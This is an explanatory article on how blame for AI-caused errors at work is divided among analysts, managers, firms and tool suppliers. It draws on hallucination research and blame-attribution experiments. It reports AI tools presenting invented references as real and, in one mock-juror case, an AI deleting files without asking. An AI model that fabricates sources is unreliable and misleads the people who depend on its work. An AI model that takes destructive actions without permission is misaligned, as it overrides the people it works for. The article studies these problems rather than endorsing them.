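# Blaming AI tools for errors at work: who is held accountable inside organisations

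## What it means to blame an AI tool for faulty work

To blame an AI tool for faulty work is to attribute an error in a report, court brief, spreadsheet or piece of software to the program that helped make it. Office workers now use generative AI, which writes text or code in response to typed requests, to draft emails, summarise documents and analyse data, and some of what it writes is false. In an article for *HR Executive*, Meghan O'Connor and Jason Stavely, partners at the US law firm Quarles & Brady, describe employees who "increasingly point to AI as the culprit" when their work is flawed, late or biased. They say employees cannot disclaim responsibility this way, because people, not software, are accountable for their work.

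That answer rules out the software but leaves open which people should be held accountable, because several people usually handle professional work before it leaves the organisation. Organisations already face this problem. Deloitte paid a refund in Australia, which Hetzscholdt, in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, counts among the costs of such errors. West Midlands Police in England cited a football match that never took place. Moon (2026), in *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations*, writes that an investigation found fabrications throughout a KPMG paper on the benefits of AI. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, lists five episodes that embarrassed governments.

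### From a prompt to a published report

In a hypothetical case, a regional health authority hires a consultancy to find out whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments. An analyst with one afternoon to summarise the research types a request (a prompt) into an AI tool that the firm licenses. The tool produces a fluent summary with forty references. Three of the articles it cites don't exist, although their authors, journals, years and titles are plausible. Invented content that someone presents as fact is a fabrication; when an AI system produces it, most people call it a hallucination.

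The analyst reads the summary, finds it sensible, tidies the wording and pastes it into the draft. That evening the manager skims all thirty pages, corrects a chart and passes the draft up. A partner reads the opening summary and signs the report off, meaning that a named person has approved it for release. The report is now a deliverable, which is finished work that goes to a colleague, a client, a court or the public. The health authority publishes it. Two weeks later a researcher complains that the report cites an article under her name that she never wrote.

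| Role | In the example | What they could have known | What they could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The analyst | That an AI tool supplied the list and nobody had looked up the titles | All three fabrications, with perhaps two hours of searching |
| Reviewer | The manager, reading the draft | That forty sources in one afternoon was suspiciously quick work | Some or all of them, by asking where the list came from or looking up the titles |
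| Manager | The same manager, assigning the work | How little time the deadline left for checking | The rush, by allowing another day or cutting the task |
| Signer | The partner | Only what the manager passed on, unless the partner asked | The release, until somebody vouched for the sources |
| Organisation | The consultancy | That tools of this kind produce fabrications | Many such errors at once, through training, rules and paid time for checking |
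| Tool supplier | The company that sells the tool | How often the tool gives false references in general, and nothing about this report | Some fabrications, through better training, built-in search or plainer warnings |

People further up the review chain know less about how a draft was produced. The analyst knew exactly where the reference list came from but had no say over the deadline. The partner could have held the report back for a week but couldn't tell which sentences the tool had written. A line at the top of the draft saying that the references came from an AI tool and still needed checking would have changed what everyone above the analyst could be expected to do. The manager's position is awkward in another way, because the manager set the tight deadline that weakened their own review.

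### Why the three references looked real

The language models behind these tools learn from an enormous body of text which strings of words are likely. They learn the form of references very well because it follows a strong pattern, but no pattern determines whether a particular article exists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model trained this way will tend to make errors on such facts even if everything in the training text is true. For example, if 20% of the birthday facts in that text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays after this first stage of training.

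Later training could teach a model to decline instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring of tests works against this. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would score −0.4 on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. This preference also encourages models to guess.

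Models have improved a good deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, includes a measure of how often a model that doesn't give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. In December 2026 the rate was 4% for the two best models, both versions of Google's Gemini 4, and at least 8% for every other model. Web search helps too, though unevenly. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked several models research questions and checked the sources they cited. For Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, search cut the rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%. The rate of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, which is still high. An analyst using a tool with search may therefore get forty real articles, a few of them credited with findings they do not contain. Someone has to open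 the articles to catch these errors, because looking up the titles would show only that the articles exist.

Reading the draft carefully is not much of a defence against fabricated citations. In a 2023 study of older models, summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Walters and Wilder found that the fabricated citations invariably used the names of real journals. They often used real authors as well, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and found that when an invented reference names a real researcher, it tends to be a prolific and much-cited one. Managers are least likely to question these names because they are the ones they are most likely to recognise.

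The same audit found a few fabrications in each of many papers, rather than many in a few papers, which makes spot checks weak. If the manager looks up five of the forty references at random, there is about a 34% chance of finding at least one of the three false ones. For a 90% chance, the manager would have to look up twenty-one. Specialist readers also miss fabrications. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints (papers that researchers post before journal review) containing references that matched no known publication, and 85.3% of the fabrications survived into the journal version. Journal reviewers mostly read for the science and do not audit the bibliography, and most managers do not audit it either. Failing to notice a fabrication is weak evidence of carelessness, rather weaker than failing to look anything up.

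### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use these three words almost interchangeably when something goes wrong, which muddles arguments about AI errors. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of an intergovernmental set of AI principles, calls them closely related yet different. The definitions here are a little narrower than the OECD's.

A person is responsible for an error if they had a duty to prevent it and a real chance of doing so. The analyst had both. The manager had a duty to review the draft but a smaller chance of catching the error, and the partner could have caught it only by asking a question that nobody had prompted. Several people can be responsible for the same error to different degrees. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab recommends asking which humans and organisations are responsible and dividing the fault among them in the correct proportion.

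Accountability means having to explain an error to someone who can impose consequences. The idea comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies it to computer systems. In his account, an actor must explain and justify what happened to a forum, which asks questions, passes judgement and may impose a sanction. Sanctions for employees range from a low rating to dismissal, and the organisation itself can be fined or have to give a refund. An analyst explains an error to the manager, the manager to the partner, and the partner to the firm's leadership and the client. A health authority explains its errors to the public.

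Whoever is held accountable need not have caused the harm. Cooper and colleagues note that institutions sometimes designate someone as accountable because of their rank, wealth or ability to explain, and a partner's signature designates the partner in roughly this way. An AI tool cannot be the accountable party at all. As Kropp, of the consultancy BCG, told Fortune (2026), nobody can hire or fire an AI system or give it a performance review.

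Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or put it right. The health authority's contract is with the consultancy, so it would normally seek compensation from the consultancy. Mike MacLellan, an Ontario lawyer, likewise says in HRD's *If AI makes an HR mistake, who's held legally accountable?* that an employer that relies on a computer program is ultimately responsible for the output. Passing the cost on to the program's supplier is difficult. Stacks Law Firm's *Prevalence of AI use in the workplace* describes inherent difficulties in extending a user's liability to the maker of the platform, and software companies have long used their terms of service to disclaim responsibility.

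When a consultancy gives a client faulty work produced with an AI tool, liability, fault and the duty to explain can fall on different parties. The consultancy may owe a refund even if its training and rules were exemplary. The analyst, who had the best chance to stop the error, may owe the client nothing but still lose their job. The partner may have to do most of the explaining despite knowing the least about the error.

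### A cause and an excuse

When the researcher's complaint reaches the firm, the analyst says that the AI made those references up. This is a claim about cause, and it may well be true, but the analyst could also have half-remembered a real article or garbled one while reformatting the list. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that of 100 faulty citations that one researcher, Ansari, found in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, 66% were total fabrications, so about a third were not entirely made up. A saved copy of the prompt and the output would usually show whether the AI caused the error.

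Even if the record supports the analyst's account, it does not follow that the analyst is not at fault. Cooper and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that blame requires both causation and a faulty action. Helen Nissenbaum, who warned in 1996 that computers would become scapegoats, compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet plays a causal role, but this does not clear whoever fired it. In the consultancy, the tool produced three false references, and people included them in a published report.

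The fact that the tool caused the error is a good excuse only if the analyst had no duty to check its output or no real chance to do so. For example, the firm may have told staff that the tool drew only on a library of verified articles, or the manager may have said to use the tool's summary as it stood and move on. In either case, the analyst has a good excuse, and much of the fault lies with whoever gave the assurance or instruction. But if the firm's policy required staff to look up every source and the analyst had time to do so, the tool's role in the error excuses very little.

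The consultancy was at fault for publishing the model's output unchecked, even if errors in that output are inevitable. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts. But anyone who knows that some references will be false has more reason to check them. Inevitability is a better excuse for a junior analyst whom nobody had warned.

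Blaming the tool can change what an employee is accused of, even when it doesn't excuse the error. An analyst who invents three articles has committed fraud, but trusting a tool's list is carelessness, which most employers would treat as a lesser offence.

### Who makes the claim, and to whom

The analyst's version is addressed to the manager, and it is also an admission of having used the tool. If the firm restricts AI use or expects staff to disclose it, that admission can lead to a second accusation.

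The manager may then repeat to the partner, on the team's behalf, that the tool was at fault. This can be a decent thing to do for a junior colleague, but it also protects the manager, because they end up discussing the tool instead of the deadline or the skimmed draft.

In public, the organisation makes the claim. The consultancy might announce that an AI tool introduced errors into the reference list and that the report's findings stand. The announcement leaves out the analyst, the manager and the partner, so outsiders cannot see the chain of people behind it. Nissenbaum anticipated this too, writing that once people have one explanation for an error, they tend to underestimate the part that humans played. The claim that the findings stand also needs separate evidence, because any finding that relied on one of the three articles now has no support.

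The consultancy can also clear the tool and blame the analyst, saying that the tool is safe when staff follow the policy and that one employee did not. A firm that has paid for licences and advertised its use of AI has an obvious interest in this version, and the supplier can support it, since model developers already advise users to verify what their systems produce. This version may be correct, but it is open to the same questions as the analyst's excuse. If the policy required a check of every source and the project budget allowed no hours for one, the analyst had little chance to do what the policy required, and much of the fault lies with the people who set the budget.

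## How observers divide blame between a worker and an AI tool

On the evidence so far, employees who say that the AI got it wrong mostly don't reduce the blame they receive. People will blame an AI if a researcher gives them the option, but they tend to blame the person who used it about as much as they would have without the AI, and sometimes more. The exceptions are mainly cases where someone hands a whole task over to a machine or where the AI seems human.

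### The path model of blame

In psychology, a blame attribution is a judgement about who is at fault and in what share. Several researchers who study AI errors draw on the path model of blame, a theory of how people reach these judgements that Bertram Malle and his colleagues published in 2014. In this model, an observer first notices that an event has broken some norm, then asks who caused it and whether they meant to. If they did, the observer weighs their reasons. If they didn't, the observer considers whether they should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether they could have (capacity).

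The analyst who pasted three invented references into a consultancy's report helped to cause the error but did not intend it. A manager who follows the path model will therefore ask whether the analyst should have looked up the titles (obligation) and had time to do so (capacity).

Saying that the AI made up the references helps the analyst on causality, because it adds a second cause, and on intent, because it rules out fraud. But blame for an accident depends on obligation and capacity, which the excuse doesn't address. The model therefore predicts that the excuse alone will do little to reduce the analyst's blame.

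The tool's share of the blame is harder to judge because, although the tool clearly helped cause the error, it is unclear what it would mean for a tool to have an obligation. How people answer that question will affect how they divide the blame.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested the path model on 199 Americans who acted as jurors in invented cases of harm involving generative AI. The participants answered yes-or-no questions about the causality, intent, obligation and capacity of the people and companies in each case, then divided the fault in percentages. The model predicted fairly well who would get more blame. When two parties had both caused harm by accident, the one with more obligation and capacity received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. The model predicted the size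 of the shares poorly. Parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance.

### When the teammate is an AI

If people blame those who had a choice, they may blame a worker more when the worker's only teammate is an AI than when it is a colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies of this question, with 1,801 participants in total. All four used short written scenarios about a two-member bank team that processes loan applications. Some participants read about an employee who worked with an AI system, and others about an employee who worked with a human colleague. In each scenario, an internal investigation found that the team had made an error but did not establish which member was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility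 between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the employee was fully responsible.

| Study | People | The error | Whom participants judged | Employee's share, AI teammate | Employee's share, human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified client finances | Another employee | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 | (same study) | Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
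| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not repay | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | (same study) | Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, observers assigned the employee more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, by between 7 and 14 points. (The paper gives the figure for falsified finances as 65.59 in one place and 64.59 in another, so the largest gap is either 14.2 or 13.2 points.) This is surprising because people usually like to deflect blame from themselves and are often suspicious of AI, and both tendencies should have shifted blame towards the AI.

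People who imagined themselves working with an AI still took only between 48 and 59 points of responsibility, though, which is close to an even split. They put somewhat less of it on the AI than people put on a colleague.

Answers in the first three studies also varied much more when the teammate was an AI than when it was a human. In the case of the falsified finances, for example, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average) was about 23 points with an AI and 11 with a human. Most people seem to split blame roughly in half between two colleagues by default, but to have no such default for a person and a machine. A worker who blames the AI therefore can't easily predict how a particular listener will divide the blame.

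Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy, meaning how free each teammate seems to choose and act independently. An AI works within instructions and limits that people set, so observers see the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden the result. In the second study, participants also divided 100 points of autonomy between the two teammates. They gave the employee about 70 points when the other teammate was an AI and 53 when it was a human colleague. In the statistical analysis, this difference accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which an AI teammate raised the responsibility assigned to the employee.

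That leaves more than half of the effect unexplained. The order of the questions is another weakness. Participants rated the AI's autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answer. A more convincing experiment would vary the AI's autonomy directly, for example by telling only half the participants that the AI had authority to approve loans by itself, and test whether the employee's share of responsibility fell.

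The researchers tested two other explanations and found support for neither. The first was that AI makes employees fear for their own value, so they take responsibility for mistakes in order to look useful. In the third study, however, an AI teammate did not make participants feel significantly more threatened, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility. The second was that people excuse an AI because they think it has no mind. Participants in the fourth study rated the AI as having less of a mind than a colleague, but their ratings of the AI's mind did not predict how they divided responsibility.

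The researchers did not preregister any of the four studies, meaning they did not publicly file their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. This left more room to choose, even unconsciously, the analyses that gave the most favourable results. That is a concern for the first study, whose 7-point gap is only just statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .036), but less so for the other three, whose gaps are larger and in the same direction. The more serious limitation is that all four studies are about bank lending and record only what people say about an imaginary error.

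### Handing the whole job to a machine

People sometimes escape blame by using a machine. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) showed this in a laboratory experiment at a German university with 149 people and real money.

Participants had five minutes to solve ten visual logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count towards the payment of another participant, the recipient. For about half of them, the delegate was another person in the experiment. For the rest, it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many errors as the people did. One of the ten answers was drawn at random, and the recipient earned extra money only if it was right. Recipients could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or deduct up to €4, setting an amount in advance for each possible case.

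After a bad outcome, they gave an average of €0.85 to people who had relied on their own work and €1.30 to people who had relied on the algorithm, so using the algorithm reduced the penalty for failure by about 44 cents. Delegating to a human made almost no difference, with averages of €0.73 for people's own failed work and €0.83 for a delegate's. Delegating to the algorithm did not significantly change the reward for a good outcome.

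This evidence is modest. Even the people whose own work had failed received a small reward on average, so "punishment" here means a smaller bonus. The 44-cent gap is barely statistically significant (p = .041) and the 10-cent gap is not significant. This is weaker support than a direct test showing that one gap is larger than the other. The participants also did not act as though they expected machines to protect them, since 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a human, a difference that could easily be chance.

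The path model suggests why observers were more lenient towards people who delegated. Those who handed the puzzles to the algorithm never saw its answers, so they could not correct them. The analyst in the consultancy, by contrast, had the tool's reference list on screen and could have looked up every title. The leniency in this experiment may therefore carry over better to errors by an AI agent (a system that carries out steps by itself) working unattended overnight than to errors in a draft that a person pasted into a report.

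Earlier research is divided on whether working with a machine reduces a person's blame or sense of responsibility. Feier and colleagues describe studies in which people who monitored an AI got less of the blame for moral wrongdoing than people in all-human teams. They also describe an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp on dividing money, in which participants felt about as responsible and guilty when they shared the decision with a machine as with a person.

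### An AI with a name and a dog

Observers also tend to hold an AI more responsible when it seems more human. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports three studies from early 2022, based on real incidents such as a hospital algorithm that passed over front-line doctors for COVID-19 vaccines. In the first, 180 people rated how far each AI seemed to have a mind, then divided 100% of the responsibility between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point on the seven-point mind scale was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company.

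These ratings can't show which way the influence runs, so the second and third studies changed the description of the AI. In the second study, some participants read about a plain vaccine algorithm, while others read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old who enjoys hiking, likes coffee and has a dog. Participants blamed the human-like version more, but this time they rated each party separately on a scale from 1 to 7, and they didn't blame the other parties any less. In the third study, Joo again required the shares to add up to 100%. The AI in this study showed violent videos to a small child. When it was called Tony instead of being described as an unnamed algorithm, participants assigned more of the responsibility to the AI and less to the company.

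It is doubtful that the company really benefited. When shares must add up to 100, any increase in the AI's share must reduce someone else's, even if participants think no better of the company. When participants could blame everyone as much as they liked, blame for the company did not fall. The third study is also statistically weak. It had 101 participants, and its results (p = .04 for the AI and .045 for the company) come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double those values, putting them above the usual .05 threshold. Even with a name and a guitar, the AI got less blame than the company.

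The finding that people put more blame on the AI itself when it is human-like is firmer, since it appeared in all three studies. It is relevant to employers who give their AI systems names and places on the organisation chart. In the BCG experiment that Fortune covered, people who reviewed a document by a named AI "employee" felt less accountable for its errors. However, none of Joo's stories includes a worker who used the AI's output, so they can't show whether observers would blame an analyst less if the tool were human-like.

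### Judging one's own mistakes

Workers also judge who is to blame for their errors, usually before anyone else does. Du, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *My Fault, Not AI's Fault*, ran an experiment with 466 participants on how employees explain their successes and failures with generative AI. Participants held mainly themselves accountable for both, but assigned some accountability to others involved. People who want to think well of themselves can be expected to take credit for success. Their acceptance of responsibility for failure is more surprising, and it fits the bank studies, where people did not shift most of the responsibility onto the AI.

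Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, found more self-serving behaviour in three preregistered studies with 1,259 people. In one, participants imagined that either they or a stranger had to divide $10 with an anonymous partner and kept $8. Before the decision, Delphi, an AI that gives moral advice, had labelled this split either ethical or unethical. Participants then rated the decision-maker from −50 (very bad, or a lot of blame) to 50 (very good, or a lot of praise).

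Participants rated themselves −11.6 and Riley −20.8 when Delphi had approved the split, but themselves −18.2 and Riley −12.9 when Delphi had called it unethical. So people judged themselves less harshly when the AI had approved the split, but judged Riley, a stranger, more harshly. Group loyalty showed a similar pattern. People were more lenient towards someone of their own gender than someone of the other gender when an AI had approved the selfish choice, but not when no AI was involved.

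If this holds at work, the analyst may sincerely believe an excuse that the manager finds weak. A manager might also accept the excuse more readily from someone on their own team than from a contractor, although nobody in these studies judged a real colleague.

The bank studies do not really contradict this. In the fourth, people also went easier on themselves than on someone else. When the teammate was an AI, they assigned themselves 55.6 points and an employee called Jo 64.1, compared with 45.3 and 55.1 when the teammate was human. The favouritism was about as large in both cases, so the AI did not cause it. The bank's AI had given no advice that anyone could cite, whereas Delphi had told people that their choice was fine. An AI that explicitly endorses a decision is more useful to someone seeking a justification than one that merely takes part.

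A third project comes closer to the analyst's position. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues had 911 people use an app that identifies mushrooms from photographs. Participants then imagined trusting a wrong identification and giving a friend a poisonous mushroom that made the friend ill. They rated each party's blame separately from 1 to 7. In the first of two experiments, they blamed themselves more than the AI (about 5.4 against 3.9). In the second, they blamed themselves and the AI about equally (4.7 and 4.6) and rated the AI's developers at 4.3.

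How much participants blamed the AI was unrelated to how much they blamed themselves (a correlation of 0.01). If they were using the AI as a scapegoat, those who blamed it more should have blamed themselves less. Participants who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (a correlation of 0.63), which suggests that many participants saw the app as an extension of the people who built it. Those who thought they could have spotted the wrong identification tended to blame themselves more, as the path model predicts, but the link was weak.

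### What happens when nobody can blame the AI

Nobody can sanction a tool, so when people feel that an AI tool is at fault, other parties have to face the consequences. One might call this gap between fault and consequences an accountability wedge. Nguyen and colleagues designed their mock-juror experiment to find out what people do with the blame they place on a tool but cannot act on.

Each participant judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the AI user who typed the request, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the remaining three. The 199 participants produced 398 records.

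Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension questions for both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. The AI received some fault in 97 (25%) of the 389 records that passed the check. People blamed the AI more often in the manuscript and data cases (40% and 37% of records) than in the kidnapping and weight-loss cases (16% and 10%). The researchers had written the deploying company into the chain of causes only in the manuscript and data cases. People who generally see AI systems as having minds were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI. This seems to conflict with Joo's results, but Joo changed how human a particular AI appeared, whereas these participants rated the systems they use every day.

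Some participants treated the AI almost as an employee with its own discretion. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting files without asking and did not want to blame the company separately. Others gave it a smaller share and said it could only do what its deployer allowed.

Saying where the AI's share of the blame went requires a view of where it should have gone. The manuscript case shows this problem clearly because three participants happened to give identical first answers.

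| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Benchmark A: the deployer takes over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Benchmark B: everyone's share grows in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Second answer, participant 1 | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
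| Second answer, participant 3 | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Benchmark A assigns the AI's share of blame to the deployer, much as an employer often answers for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues use the term blame leakage for any blame that shifts from the deployer to the victim or the user relative to this benchmark. Participant 1 leaked nothing, participant 2 leaked eight points and participant 3 leaked twenty-five. Benchmark B removes the AI and scales the other shares up to 100. Participant 2's answer matches this benchmark, because 12, 47 and 41 are the original shares rescaled. Participant 3 still leaked blame, and assigned the deployer less fault than before the AI was removed.

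Across all the records that blamed the AI, blame leaked in 71 of 97 (73%) under benchmark A and in 26 of 95 (27%) under benchmark B. The second count excludes two records in which the AI received 100% of the fault, because that leaves nothing to rescale. The higher figure is right for readers who think the company behind an AI should answer for all of its faults, and the lower one for readers who only want to know whether people actively shifted blame onto the user or the victim.

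An employee is in the position of the user, who picked up some of the AI's blame in 48 of the 97 records under benchmark A and in 16 of the 95 under benchmark B. These are about 12% and 4% of all 389 records, most of which involved nobody blaming the AI to begin with. Ruling out the AI therefore shifts some blame onto users, but only in a minority of cases. Some of the shift may also be noise, because every participant learned that the AI could not bear fault and no comparison group simply answered the same question twice.

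The cases also leave out most of the people in an office. The deployer corresponds roughly to the tool's supplier, but there is no manager who set a deadline or partner who signed off the work. In a real firm, observers could divide the remaining blame among more people.

### A harmful post that nobody read properly

Only one of these experiments has someone publish AI-written text after barely looking at it. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore in a preregistered experiment in 2023. Participants read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and puts it online. In the harmful version, the post turns out to be full of disinformation. Robin had written it with an ordinary language model, with a model trained further on Robin's own writing, or by hand from information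 on the internet. Participants then rated how much blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

Using AI did not significantly reduce the blame Robin received in any of the three countries where the researchers could compare it with writing without AI. A programming error spoiled the no-AI condition in Singapore. British participants blamed Robin 11 points more for using the ordinary model than for writing without AI, and 13 points more for using the personalised one. American and Chinese participants showed no significant difference. With the ordinary model, Robin got about 5 points more blame in the United States and 3 points less in China. The researchers had not registered predictions about these comparisons, so the British result in particular needs to be replicated.

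When the post was helpful, however, using the ordinary model lowered Robin's credit by 19 points in the United Kingdom, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. A worker who uses an off-the-shelf tool therefore seems to get less praise for good work but full blame for bad work. With the personalised model, Robin kept nearly as much credit as for writing by hand.

### Why the results differ

The experiments put people in different relationships with the AI, which explains much of the disagreement. The most important difference is probably whether the human could check the output.

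| Experiment | What the human did | Could they have checked the AI's work? | What happened to the human's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Handed over the whole task | No | Fell slightly |
| Bank team | Worked alongside the AI | Not specified | Rose, compared with a human teammate |
| Mushroom app | Followed a recommendation | Partly, from the photograph or by asking an expert | Equalled or exceeded the AI's |
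| Blog post | Skimmed the text and published it | Yes | Stayed about the same, or rose in the UK |

Blame decreased only in the experiment where checking was impossible. This pattern fits the path model, but it comes from comparing separate experiments with different people and tasks. None of the experiments varied only the chance to check.

Results also depend on how people record their answers. On a slider with a human at one end and an AI at the other, blaming one party more means blaming the other less, which may exaggerate how much people want to excuse either. When people rated each party separately, they were willing to blame both the AI and the humans. Splitting the cost of a refund between a firm and its supplier is like using the slider, because the shares have to add up to 100%. Discipline is more like separate ratings, because a firm can warn an analyst without blaming the manager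 any less. The analyst could therefore get the same warning even after persuading everyone that the tool was terrible.

The seriousness of an error affects how observers divide blame less than one might expect. In the bank experiment, they divided responsibility in nearly the same way whether the team had falsified clients' finances or mixed up file numbers. This matters because most faulty work resembles the mixed-up file numbers, while most of the other experiments use discrimination, poisoning or fraud. Greater harm may increase the total amount of blame, as the mushroom ratings suggest, without changing how people divide it.

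Only the puzzle experiment involved real money, and the effect there was worth less than half a euro. In the other studies, people judged characters in a story and had nothing at stake themselves. The mock jurors, however, faced a problem like that of a manager who knows that a finding of fault will lead to a dismissal. In a last round, Nguyen and colleagues showed them how their percentages would affect the victim's compensation under legal rules with sharp cut-offs, such as one that denies a victim any money at 50% fault. Participants moved across a cut-off in 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 among those who saw rules without cut-offs. Those who crossed a cut-off and explained why tended to cite some new fact about the case and did not mention the money. One juror lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49% but otherwise repeated the same reasoning.

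The blog post is the closest available match to a faulty deliverable, because Robin had the text, could have read it and released it anyway. The mushroom app is the next closest, because someone trusts a wrong answer and passes it on to a person who relies on it. The bank studies fit a shared workflow in which nobody can reconstruct who did what, and the puzzle experiment fits work an AI agent does unsupervised.

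Even Robin's case is simpler than the analyst's. Robin has no boss, and participants know that an AI wrote the post. A manager who hears that the AI made up the references must first decide whether to believe it, and may already be annoyed that the analyst mentioned the tool only after the client complained. The manager also set the deadline and so has a personal interest in who is blamed, which the participants in these experiments did not.

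## How attributing a draft to an AI changes the way managers check it

Managers probably check a draft more carefully when they expect to answer for errors they miss, and hearing that an AI wrote it might weaken that expectation. The main experiment on this question found no significant effect among managers as a whole. However, managers whose organisation charts already include AI agents caught fewer errors when told that an "AI employee" had written the documents than when told that an AI tool had.

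### Why people check more when they expect questions

In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on how accountability affects judgement, treating accountability as the belief that one will have to justify oneself. Le and Kunz explain in *When humans stop thinking* that this belief should make people more careful. People who expect questions, and who may suffer for a bad answer, try to anticipate objections, so they look harder for mistakes before they commit themselves. Earlier studies that Le and Kunz cite found that accountability made people more attentive and less overconfident.

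In the consultancy, a manager who expects the partner to ask where forty references came from has a reason to ask the analyst first. This expectation improves the check only if the manager has it while reading the draft, because an unexpected question after publication comes too late.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, argue that calling an AI tool an "employee" can change who people think is responsible for its mistakes. People who draft something with an AI tool tend to see its mistakes as their own, as they would with a spreadsheet. If an AI "employee" wrote the draft, the mistakes seem to belong to the employee. Managers still have a reason to check a human employee's work, because they usually answer for their team. In The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles suggests that managers don't feel the same responsibility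 for an AI employee, whose mistakes they can blame on the technical team or the executives who wanted it.

### Identical documents, three stated authors

The fullest account of the experiment is a March 2026 draft that Wiles and colleagues mark as preliminary. Some details may have changed in a later version, which came out in July according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The main results also appear in the public abstract for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026).

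The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. About 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. Roughly a week later, 857 of the 1,261 returned for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813.

Each manager had 20 minutes to check as many as they could of five documents containing planted errors. HR managers checked job descriptions and finance managers checked budget documents. Managers in the same field received the same documents, but the researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three descriptions of the author. The first group read that they themselves had produced the drafts with an AI tool. The second read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The third read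 that the author was Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

The main measure of checking was the F1 score, which combines the share of errors that a manager caught (recall) with the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, suppose a document contains ten errors and a manager flags six passages, four of which are real errors. Recall is 4/10, precision is 4/6 and F1 is 0.5. Managers get a lower score if they miss errors or if they flag everything.

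Managers then decided whether to ask for another reviewer. When this was free, 98% of the AI-tool group said yes, which tells us little, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who asked for review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their leadership, the AI system and anyone else.

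| Measure | All managers, AI tool | Change with AI employee | Managers with AI on the chart, AI tool | Change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Share of errors caught | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for costly review | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Accountability: themselves | 59 | −1.7 | 51 | −9.3 |
| Accountability: the AI system | 14 | +3.2 | 19 | +8.4 |

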